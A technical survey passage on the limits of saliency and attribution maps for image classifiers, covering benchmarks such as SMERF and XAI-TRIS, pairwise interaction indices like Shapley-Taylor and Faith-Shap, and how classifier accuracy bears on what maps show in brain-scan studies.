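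Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that is supposed to recognise baseball bats but relies on a hitter and a glove. Suppose it gives a score of 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. In a photograph with both, Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. In a photograph with only the glove, the score is 0 whether or not the glove is covered, so its Shapley value is 0.

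The glove's pixels may be identical in the two photographs, and neither map shows why their attribution differs. The second map is also easy to misread, because the glove still matters in the sense that adding a hitter would raise the score to 1. Methods that cover parts of an image can't detect this, because they never add anything. A radiologist could face the same difficulty if a network counted a shadow on a scan as evidence of disease only when it also detected fluid nearby.

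### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues built the SMERF benchmark to test attribution maps on networks that have to combine image regions. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects placed at random on a black background. Each image has an A, a B or no letter, and may also have a large box (10 by 10 pixels), a small box (4 by 4 pixels) or both, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers labelled the images by a chosen rule, trained a convolutional network, and tested it on new images of each combination. Because the combinations differ by single objects, high accuracy on all of them shows which objects the network needs.

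They used seven rules. In one, the label depends only on whether the large box is present, and in another, only on whether the letter is A or B. The other five involve several objects. One of these gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. The remaining four are conditional. For example, if the small box is present, the label depends on the large box, and otherwise it depends on the letter.

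The main measure is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the objects the rule uses for that image. A method passes if this share is above one half. For the single-object rules, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. None of them multiplies by the pixel value, so they don't automatically give the black background a score of zero, which probably explains part of their poor results.

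The average share fell for every method when the rules needed several objects. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. One version of DeepLIFT had succeeded on every combination of objects for both simple rules. Among the five complex rules, the only such success was a version of LRP on the rule that needs both boxes. Results also varied more within a rule. For one conditional rule, most methods succeeded when only the small box was present, but all failed whenever the large box was present.

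Part of the decline was unrelated to combining evidence, because even for the single-object rules, attribution moved to irrelevant objects when the image contained more of them. In the examples Kim and colleagues show, integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object, whichever rule the network had learned. In one image, the large box received the most attribution even for networks that could classify the image without it.

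The drop from simple to complex rules also appeared in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and in adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training improved the results of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for the simple rules but didn't remove the drop. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below one half, even for the simple rules.

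SMERF's correct answers are debatable when an object is missing. If the label is 0 because the large box is present and the small one isn't, SMERF's correct answer is a map that highlights the large box. The missing box matters just as much but has no pixels to highlight. The main result doesn't depend on such cases alone, since methods also failed when both boxes were present.

The benchmark is also lenient, because it tests only whether a map marks the right objects. A map that puts half of its attribution on each box would get a perfect result whether the network needed both boxes or either one. The falling scores are therefore a problem in addition to the ambiguity in the table of rules, since maps of networks that combine evidence often fail to show even which regions the networks combine.

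### Networks that learned logic gates

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 datasets from logical rules. Most of the rules pass a few inputs through AND, OR or XOR gates and combine the results with another gate. Many of the datasets also include inputs that never affect the answer. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets, and based their main results on the roughly 75 per cent of networks that classified every test case correctly. They tested 14 methods that give one score per input.

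In their simplest test, a method fails on a case if at least one input needed for the answer scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The average failure rate ranged from 25 per cent for integrated gradients to 53 per cent for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP failed on 40 per cent. The test is strict. With two needed and two irrelevant inputs, for example, random scores would fail in five cases out of six. But the needed inputs completely determine the answer in these datasets, and even the best method scored at least one of them too low in a quarter of cases.

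All methods had trouble with datasets that included XOR gates. Many also did worse when an answer needed all the inputs, as in a positive AND, than when one input was enough, as in a positive OR. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had more trouble when one input was enough. The next table shows which of the 14 methods did best and worst with each type of gate, based on their average rank across several kinds of test.

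| Gates in the data | Best average rank | Worst average rank |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Integrated gradients, 4.5 | LRP for transformers, 10.9 |
| OR | LRP-Rollout, 3.8 | Grad-CAM++, 9.9 |
| XOR | Feature permutation, 3.5 | Grad-CAM++, 10.1 |
| AND and OR | Integrated gradients, 2.4 | LRP, 11.8 |
| All three | Attention weights, 3.4 | LRP for transformers, 11.1 |

Feature permutation shuffles one input's values between cases and records how the output changes. LRP-Rollout and attention weights both rely on how much a transformer uses each input when processing the others. A good rank means only that a method did better than the others, and no method was fully reliable with any type of gate.

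In another test, Schwenke and Atzmueller removed every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained a new network on the rest. On average, the new networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than strict logic allows using only the remaining inputs, depending on the attribution method. Allowing for sensible guesses about the missing inputs reduced the gap to between 4 and 21 points. The new networks must therefore have learned something from which inputs were missing, as in the retraining tests on photographs. A map's overall pattern can contain information about the class even when its highest scores are on the wrong inputs.

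Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that some apparent mistakes in the attributions may be faithful to the network, because even a network that always picks the right class produces output scores with small errors, and an irrelevant input may affect those scores slightly. They also note that most of the datasets are small and that the ranking of methods may differ on other tasks. They handled negative attribution scores generously, choosing for each method whichever of three treatments gave the fewest failures on the simplest test.

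They also argue that XOR is rare in real images. Objects are mostly combinations of parts (AND) that can take many forms (OR), and one thing seldom rules out another, so a dog in a photograph doesn't mean that there is no cat. They think this is why maps often work reasonably well in practice. XOR does seem rare among whole objects, but less so among pixels. The white ball on a dark background and the dark ball on a bright one, from the discussion of signs, are both visible as balls, while a white ball on a white background is not, which is the pattern of XOR. Even if XOR were absent from photographs, AND and OR would still make maps ambiguous, since both give (0.5, 0.5).

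### Two shapes that matter only as a pair

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested XOR in images. Every picture has a T-shaped figure near the top left and an L-shaped one near the bottom right, each either brighter or darker than the background. If both are brighter or both are darker, the picture belongs to one class, and otherwise it belongs to the other. Neither shape's brightness alone predicts the class. Networks with several layers learned the task with an average accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent.

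Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods by how closely the absolute values of their maps matched the pixels of the two shapes. On backgrounds of smooth, cloudy noise, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network did better than nearly all of them. The best methods were PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn patterns from the training data. The researchers say this is to be expected, because both shapes are in the same places in every picture.

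The smooth background, as well as XOR, could explain the poor results. Neighbouring pixels in smooth noise resemble each other, so the background can act as a suppressor. The edge detector also beat nearly all methods on smooth backgrounds in a task with a single shape that moved around, where the class didn't depend on a pair.

The benchmark's correct answer shows this limit more clearly than the scores do. It marks the same pixels, those of both shapes, for every picture in both classes. A perfect map would therefore show where to look but not why a picture belongs to one class rather than the other.

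### Where the evidence is, and what it is

A map also doesn't show what the network detected in the region it highlights. In Böhle and colleagues' example, a bright hippocampus doesn't show whether the network detected shrinkage or an unusual shape, because both involve the same voxels.

Take a row of four voxels and write $m_i = 1$ if tissue is missing from voxel $i$ and 0 if it is there. One network measures shrinkage and the other looks for a notch, meaning two neighbouring voxels without tissue:

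$$f_{\text{shrinkage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4), \qquad f_{\text{notch}} = \max(m_1 m_2,\ m_2 m_3,\ m_3 m_4).$$

For a patient with $m = (0, 1, 1, 0)$, both networks give a score of 1. With a healthy baseline of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients both produce the map (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) for each network. For a patient with $m = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, the shrinkage network gives 1 and the notch network gives 0. A doctor who saw only the first patient's map couldn't predict this disagreement.

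The notch network can't be additive, because a notch consists of two voxels together. Many shapes also depend on combinations of pixels, so when a map doesn't show what the network detected, it is often missing an interaction between neighbouring pixels. Böhle and colleagues found a correlation between relevance in the hippocampus and its volume, but make no claim about the cause. The correlation fits a network that measures shrinkage, but a network that responds to shape could also produce it if the shape changes as the tissue shrinks.

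*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) shows a similar case with faces. It uses classifiers for 40 attributes, including "big nose" and "pointy nose". In its example, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all highlighted the nose for both attributes, and the maps for "big nose" looked the same as those for "pointy nose".

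Their alternative is to edit the face. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, supplies the code. They change the code gradually in the direction that lowers one classifier's score, usually until the score has fallen by 0.6, and rebuild the image. The edited face shows what that classifier responds to. They then give it to a second classifier and calculate

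$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in the second score}}{\text{change in the first score}}.$$

Editing faces to look less pointy-nosed produced an average relative change of −0.86 for "big nose", meaning that the "big nose" score rose nearly as much as the "pointy nose" score fell. Editing faces to lower the "big nose" score produced a change of −0.42 for "pointy nose". The two classifiers respond to nearly opposite features in the same part of the image.

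Signed maps might have revealed part of this. If one score were exactly the negative of the other, their gradients would have the same absolute values but opposite signs at every pixel. But even a signed map wouldn't describe or depict a pointier nose. The edited images are also limited, because they can show only changes that the autoencoder can generate. Cohen and colleagues warn that some features a classifier relies on may therefore go undetected.

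### Whether a map is good enough as a summary

An attribution map can be a useful summary even though it leaves out interactions, just as an average temperature is useful even though it hides the difference between day and night. The omission is reasonable when the interactions have little effect, which one can measure for a single image.

LIME already does most of the work, because the quality of its additive fit shows how much of the classifier's behaviour the summary captures. These are the best fits for the four rules, with equal weight on all four on-off cases:

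| Rule | Best additive fit | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 100% |
| AND | $0.5a + 0.5b - 0.25$ | 67% |
| OR | $0.5a + 0.5b + 0.25$ | 67% |
| XOR | $0.5$ | 0% |

The first three rules have the same coefficients for $a$ and $b$ and differ only in the constant and the quality of the fit, which a heatmap doesn't show. If the explained variation were printed next to the map, readers would at least have a warning about XOR and could see that AND and OR involve more than separate contributions.

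Enouen and Liu propose a test for a whole dataset. They prove that Shapley values can answer every question about a set of possible models only if none of those models has interactions. They therefore suggest training an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

If it matches the original classifier's accuracy, or can easily learn to imitate its predictions, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. Otherwise, users should be wary.

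However, matching accuracy is too weak a test. With a cut-off of 0.5, the additive fits for AND and OR classify all four cases correctly, but both have the same map as the average. Comparing the scores themselves, as in the table, is safer.

Additive models, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features, often do as well as any other model on tabular data. Enouen and Liu report that they do far worse on images, including in their own bird classification experiment. They suggest that researchers may not yet know how to train additive models well on images, or that people may trust Shapley values too much for images. Fitting one additive model to a whole dataset is also a stricter test than a single map requires. A model with one curve per pixel can hardly handle birds that appear in different places, while a map only has to describe how the parts of one photograph contribute. A classifier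 that fails the dataset test may still be nearly additive on some photographs, so the fit is worth checking for each image.

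## Methods that score pairs and groups of inputs

A poor additive fit is a sign that inputs act together, but it doesn't show which ones or how. Some methods therefore score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. They start from the interaction defined in the previous section, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, 0 for the average and −2 for XOR. The interaction distinguishes AND, OR and the average, which all have the same map under Shapley values.

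It also distinguishes the shrinkage network from the notch network, which had identical maps for the patient missing tissue from the second and third voxels. The interaction of those two voxels is 0 in the shrinkage network and 1 in the notch network. The dog's two ears have an interaction of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, because either ear alone adds the full 0.6.

Someone who suspects that two inputs interact, such as the hitter and the glove, can measure the interaction by running the classifier four times: with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither. Finding interacting pairs that nobody suspects is harder, because an image contains so many pairs and because an interaction can depend on what else is visible.

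### Averaging over the rest of the image

Let $T$ be the set of other inputs that are present. The interaction of $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if at least two of a dog's three parts are visible, and 0 otherwise. When the third part is hidden, the network needs both of the other two to score 1, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When the third part is visible, either of the other two is enough, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A single score for the pair has to average over such cases, and researchers disagree about how to weight them.

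The oldest proposal, the Shapley interaction index, treats the pair as one player, adds all players in random order and averages $\Delta_{ij}$ over the sets of players that come before the pair. Single inputs keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the class score, so the total no longer matches that score once the pair scores are added.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores completeness. In the version for pairs, the score of a single input is its effect when added alone to the baseline, and the pairs share everything else, including the effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the single and pair scores whose sums best predict the class score when parts of the input are missing. The prediction must be exact for the full input and the baseline.

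All three indices are linear in the model, treat interchangeable inputs alike and give a pair a score of zero if one of its members never has any effect. Only the Shapley values meet these requirements and completeness for single inputs, but many indices meet them for pairs, so each proposal needs a further rule. The table shows the results for a function that is 1 only if three inputs are all present.

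| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

With two inputs present, the true output is 0. Summing the relevant scores gives 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap, so Faith-Shap is closer. With one input present, Shapley-Taylor matches the true output exactly, while Faith-Shap gives −1/6.

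Different methods can even give the same pair scores of opposite sign. Tsai and colleagues imagine a job for up to 11 people that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit of output, and friction between each pair reduces the total by 0.1, so one would expect pair scores of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index 0 and Shapley-Taylor +0.1. One person alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each individual a score of zero and must divide the full output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs.

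Dhamdhere and colleagues give another counterexample, a majority rule like that of the dog's three parts. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they find unexpected for a function built entirely from interactions. With three inputs, Faith-Shap also gives zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3. Zero is defensible as an average of 1 and −1, but it hides both values. A pair score therefore means little unless the reader knows which index produced it.

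### Pair scores from derivatives and relevance

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each pixel its attribution, and the second divides that attribution among all the pixels. For two different pixels the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

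The second derivative measures how the sensitivity to one pixel changes as the other gets brighter. For AND, written as $ab$, both $\Gamma_{ab}$ and $\Gamma_{ba}$ are 1/4, and each input also gets 1/4 individually. The four scores add up to the output of 1, but only half of it goes to the pair, even though the output is 0 when either input is 0.

ReLU networks cause a worse problem, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For example, the function $\max(0, 2a + b - 1)$ has two flat pieces, and its second derivative is nonzero only at the crease between them. A numerical calculation would almost certainly miss the crease and give an interaction of 0, when the true value is 1. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve avoids this, but the scores are then for a slightly different network.

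The calculation is easier for models that compare two inputs, such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP turns each input into a list of numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. The double integral splits into two single ones because CLIP combines the image and the caption only in this final product. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) measure the interaction between the whole image and the whole caption against two baselines, a black image and a row of padding symbols, and divide it among pairs of an image patch and a word. The pair scores add up to the interaction, which equals CLIP's own score only if the baselines score close to zero.

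Eberle and colleagues extended LRP to similar models in 2020. If $r_{ik}$ is pixel $i$'s share of the $k$-th number for one image, and $r'_{jk}$ is pixel $j$'s share for the other, the pair's score is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k r_{ik}\, r'_{jk}.$$

These scores depend on the LRP rule, as single scores do. Both methods link a region of one input to a region of the other, but neither shows whether a classifier needs two regions of the same photograph.

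### The number of pairs

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Dividing it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels leaves 196 patches and 19,110 pairs. Measuring every pair against an otherwise blank image then takes 19,307 runs of the classifier, with one for the blank image, 196 for the single patches and 19,110 for the pairs. Averaging each pair's score exactly over all combinations of the other patches would take $2^{196}$ runs, or about $10^{59}$.

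Sampling averages over randomly chosen combinations instead of all of them. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses one sampling procedure for all three indices and for groups of any size. Tsai and colleagues measured how many runs such estimates need on 15-word film reviews, where an exact answer takes 32,768 runs. Faith-Shap needed 887 runs to bring the average squared error below 0.001, Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781, and the Shapley interaction index needed 3,960. They attribute the difference to regression, which they used only for Faith-Shap.

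Sampling doesn't reduce the number of scores to estimate, though. One CLIP example in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) has 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text, which makes 25,425 pairs. By default, the method first scores each input individually and keeps only the 72 strongest, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This filter may discard interactions the method is meant to find, such as those between two inputs that matter only through an XOR, because each of those inputs has a Shapley value of zero.

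Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing all groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. A group's term changes sign whenever one of its members is switched on or off. XOR needs only a constant and one term for the pair:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^{a+b}.$$

If only one term were large, switching inputs one at a time and watching for a change of sign would reveal its members, but 1,000 inputs would require 1,000 tests. SPEX instead switches carefully chosen sets of inputs and identifies the members from the pattern of changes, much as an error-correcting code locates damaged bits in a message. It handles about 1,000 inputs and groups of up to roughly five. Its main setting takes 31,488 runs for between 93 and 215 inputs, a range that would include an image divided into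 196 patches. The method can fail when many groups each have a small effect.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model runs by a factor of about ten by also assuming that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. They hide random sets of inputs, record the outputs, train a collection of small decision trees to predict them, and extract the terms from the trees. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, they removed one member at a time from the strongest groups. On average, more than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

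XOR is an exception, because it has a term for the pair but none for either input alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when important groups don't contain smaller important ones.

### Whether group scores predict the model better

Kang and colleagues hid random sets of inputs from a language model and tested how well several kinds of scores predicted its output. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation explained, for texts with 32 to 63 inputs. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding.

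| Scores | Film reviews | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, SPEX | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Pairs, Faith-Banzhaf | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pairs, Faith-Shap | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Single inputs, LIME | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Single inputs, SHAP | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.07 |

Faith-Banzhaf is fitted like Faith-Shap but weights every combination of hidden inputs equally. It did much better than LIME on all three datasets, and groups larger than pairs added little at this length. Faith-Shap's pair scores, however, did worse than LIME's single-input scores on two of the three datasets. Faith-Shap gives the most weight to cases where nearly all or nearly none of the inputs are hidden, while the test typically hid about half. Pair scores can therefore greatly improve predictions, but a poor match between the weighting and the test can cancel the benefit.

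For longer texts, Kang and colleagues could compare SPEX only with methods that score inputs individually. With 128 to 255 inputs, SPEX reached 0.82 on film reviews and 0.67 on DROP, while LIME reached 0.63 and 0.43.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on CLIP with 50 captioned photographs. Each photograph's 48 patches and the words of its caption made 60 to 85 inputs. On average across this dataset and three text datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear fit with one score per input. The linear fit stopped improving as they added more runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, so the linear fit's shortfall wasn't just sampling error. About 200 terms were enough for the captioned photographs.

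Baniecki and colleagues also found that pair scores did better than single scores on CLIP, in versions of the pointing game and the deletion and insertion tests adapted to pairs. However, CLIP suits pair scores because its output is a comparison between words and image regions. The results are weaker evidence for using pair scores on ordinary classifiers, which have no caption to match.

Good predictions don't prove that a method has found the right groups. HotpotQA has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. In one 128-sentence text, its strongest group of three was exactly the three labelled sentences. But the labels record what a person would need, so this tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The logic-gate datasets come closer to having a known answer, and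 Schwenke and Atzmueller report that pair scores help distinguish the rules in them.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a model that described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the picture into a 6-by-8 grid and blurred cells to hide them. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog, such as its two ears, had negative interactions with each other. They conclude that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. The scores would also fit a simpler explanation, that each object just makes the other easier to recognise.

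### What pair scores leave open

Pair scores depend on the baseline just as single scores do, and hiding many patches still produces unnatural images. Baniecki and colleagues address the second problem by keeping each patch with a probability $p$, which they can set above one half so that the images stay recognisable. The scores can then also depend on $p$.

Pairwise scores can also miss effects that involve three or more inputs. For example, the XOR of three inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on. The interaction of two of them is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when the third is off and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when it is on. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, so the pair seems not to interact. Scoring triples would solve this, but an image split into 196 patches has more than 1.2 million triples.

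The 19,110 pair scores don't fit on one heatmap. One solution is to let the reader select a region and colour the others by their interaction with it. This works well for captions, where each word can have its own map. In an example from *MultiSHAP* (2025), the map for the word "plates" is strongest on the plates in the picture. Another example explains a confident mistake by showing that the strongest positive interactions link background words to unrelated patches. When both regions are in one photograph, there are no words to choose from, so a reader would have to look through up to 196 maps.

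Adding the pair scores back into single scores produces an ordinary heatmap but makes the scores ambiguous again. In Baniecki and colleagues' method, an input's single score is its own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions. With $p = 0.5$, the score is 0 + 0.5 for AND, 1 − 0.5 for OR and 0.5 + 0 for the average, so the three maps are again identical. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores and call for better ways to display them.

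### Maps of concepts and parts

A complete list of interactions would still not include names for features, such as "notch" or "pointed nose". Concept-based maps are meant to supply those names. Each starts from a recognisable concept that the network may have learned to detect, such as stripes or fur, and shows where it occurs in the image, often with an estimate of how much it contributed to the score. Moeller and colleagues mention a version for CLIP that draws maps for concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database. Such a map can show what the network detected only if the chosen concept matches something the network uses.

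A related approach builds the classifier around named parts. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents an image classifier whose class score is exactly the sum of one term per part. Its main test replaces a part with the same part from an image of another class. On collections of similar-looking classes, such as bird species, the term for that part then pointed to the new part's class in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5 per cent. The terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

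The parts' scores also predicted the effect of removal fairly well. Ordering the parts by score improved the deletion and insertion results by 15.7 and 16.7 percentage points over a random order, compared with at most 12.0 and 10.4 for competing models. The terms barely affect one another, so a list of single scores loses little information. But the model was specially built to have this property, and an existing classifier would need retraining to have it. A high score for a bird's beak also does not show whether its shape or colour mattered.

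## How the classifier's performance limits what a map means

A list of interactions describes a network more fully than a heatmap does, but even a complete description of a bad classifier contains no information about a disease. This is the fourth limit that Böhle and colleagues list. They add that better classifiers are more likely to use meaningful patterns. Shortening this to "map quality depends on accuracy" makes it ambiguous, and evidence for one meaning isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

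### Two readings of a map

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers from each brain scan: the shrinkage of the hippocampus, $h$, and the brightness of one corner of the image, $c$, which is unrelated to Alzheimer's disease. Training fails and produces the model $f = c$. For a scan with $h = 2$ and $c = 3$, gradient times input assigns 0 to the hippocampus and 3 to the corner. The map describes the model perfectly, but it provides no evidence about Alzheimer's disease because the model predicts the disease no better than chance.

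Someone who reads a map as evidence about a disease makes two inferences. The first is that a bright region affected the model's score. The second is that a region that affected the score is related to the disease. A map can support the first inference even if the model performs poorly, but it can support the second only if the model performs well.

A classifier that does clearly better than chance on new images must be using something associated with the class. If the inputs it uses were, taken together, independent of the class, its predictions would be too, and with two equally common classes it would be right on half of all new images. But this holds only for the inputs as a whole, so a particular bright region in the map may still be a suppressor or a source of the classifier's errors.

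Whether a classifier's accuracy is clearly better than chance depends on the size of the test set. Böhle and colleagues tested their network on 60 people. For a classifier that guesses, accuracy on 60 people has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/60}$, or about 6.5 percentage points, so a network that has learned nothing could score 60 per cent.

A network's accuracy might also affect how faithfully a map describes it. For example, a poorly trained network may have noisier gradients, which may make gradient-based methods less faithful. So if maps match a known right answer more closely for accurate networks, it may be because those networks use the right pixels more or because the methods work better on them.

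### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues measured the relation between the two kinds of accuracy on brain scans with artificial lesions. The scans were single slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions were bright spots that loosely resemble the white matter damage found in ageing brains. To make them, the researchers smoothed random noise, cut blobs out of it and sorted the blobs by compactness,

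$$\frac{4\pi A}{p^2},$$

where $A$ is a blob's area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a strip eight times as long as it is wide 0.31. Round lesions had to be above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Each image received three to five lesions of one kind at random places in the brain, and the network had to tell which kind they were.

The networks were versions of VGG-16, whose convolutional layers form five blocks. Medical images are scarce, so researchers often pre-train a network on another task and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on the task of interest. Some of these networks were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, and the others were pre-trained to tell women's brain scans from men's. Oliveira and colleagues fine-tuned only the first block, the first two, and so on up to all five, and left the remaining blocks unchanged.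 They trained 15 networks for each depth and kept the few most accurate.

They then computed maps by seven methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation. If $L$ is the set of lesion pixels and $T$ is an equally large set of the map's strongest pixels, the explanation accuracy is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

For example, if the lesions cover 200 pixels and 120 of the map's 200 strongest pixels lie on them, the precision is 0.6. All the comparisons used the same 2,371 test images, which every network had classified correctly.

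Every network with at least two fine-tuned blocks was more than 90 per cent accurate, and the ImageNet networks were generally more accurate than the brain-scan networks. Precision mostly rose with the depth of fine-tuning, although for some methods it levelled off or fell slightly at four blocks. With only one or two fine-tuned blocks, all the methods produced worse maps for the ImageNet networks than for the brain-scan networks. Deconvolution did particularly badly on the ImageNet networks, where its strongest pixels tended to form a regular grid over the whole brain.

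*Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, reports a correlation above 0.9 between classification accuracy and explanation accuracy for almost every combination of attribution method and pre-training.

These correlations may be weaker evidence than they look, because each seems to rest on only five averages, one for each depth, and the networks with one fine-tuned block were far less accurate than the rest. A single outlier can produce a high correlation. Suppose networks with accuracies of 75, 95, 96, 97 and 98 per cent had precisions of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation would be 0.93, but it would be −0.45 among the four accurate networks.

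### The same benchmark at equal accuracy

Depth and accuracy changed together in this experiment, so Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks whose accuracy was close to 90 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy of these networks in per cent.

| Fine-tuned blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 74.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
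| Pre-trained on brain scans | 80.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

The match failed with one fine-tuned block, where no network came near 90 per cent accuracy. It was close at the other depths, and there the networks pre-trained on brain scans consistently had better maps, even at three and four blocks, where they were slightly less accurate.

Lower accuracy also affected the two groups differently. The brain-scan networks' maps were about as good as those of the best brain-scan networks, but the ImageNet networks' maps were much worse than those of the best ImageNet networks, which were close to 100 per cent accurate. A user who knows only that a network is 89 per cent accurate therefore can't tell how good its maps are.

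The comparison may be a little unfair to the ImageNet networks. They could reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy, so the ones matched at 89 per cent may be unusually badly trained. That accuracy is closer to normal for the brain-scan networks.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks still contain filters for things like cats and dogs, and that these filters interfere with methods that pass a signal backwards through the network. That would be a fault in the maps. But the leftover filters may respond to the folds of the brain and push the class score up or down. In that case, a faithful map should highlight the folds, and the fault would lie in the network. Precision can't distinguish these cases, but replacing a patch of the highlighted background with other brain tissue and rerunning the network would help.

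The lesion mask isn't an exact record of what the network uses either. Telling round lesions from irregular ones may require only their outlines. A square lesion of 7 by 7 pixels has 24 pixels on its border and 25 inside, so a map that marks the border and the surroundings would have a precision of 49 per cent, even if the network used exactly those pixels. Precision can also be biased upwards. Even for a VGG-16 with random weights, most of the methods gave higher scores to lesions than to the rest of the brain, probably because lesions are bright, so a map can have some precision without any training of the network.

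Individual maps ranged from very good to very poor even when the network was highly accurate. All of them were for correctly classified images, so neither the network's accuracy nor a correct classification of a given scan shows that the scan's map is right.

### The amount of training data

More training data usually makes a classifier more accurate, and it can also change which regions a map highlights. *How can data augmentation improve attribution maps for disease subtype explainability?* tests this on artificial data that imitate the difference between healthy and demented brains, with two patient subtypes that have damage in different regions. Gradient maps could mix the regions of the two subtypes when the training set was small, but could characterise both accurately when it was large. Simple data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, made the maps from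 a small set more coherent.

A mixed map needn't be a mistake, though. Let $a$ and $b$ be the damage in the two regions. A patient of one subtype has $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and a patient of the other has $(0, 1)$. The networks

$$f = a + b, \qquad f = \max(a, b)$$

both give every patient a score of 1 and every healthy person 0. The gradient of the sum is (1, 1) for both subtypes, so the map mixes them. The gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other. Both maps are correct about their networks. If a small training set tends to produce a network like the sum, the mixed map is a faithful description of a network that doesn't treat the subtypes differently, and it would mislead only someone who wanted to learn about the subtypes.

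### Scans that the network gets wrong

The map of a misclassified scan can accurately describe how the network reached its answer, but it is not evidence that the patient has the predicted disease. Böhle and colleagues averaged their Alzheimer's maps separately for correct and wrong diagnoses. The LRP maps of healthy people misclassified as patients showed relevance in much the same regions as those of real patients, but less of it. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network had found structures that often accompany the disease, though in a less compelling form. The lower relevance may also just reflect a lower class score. In either case, the location of the bright regions would not reveal the mistake.

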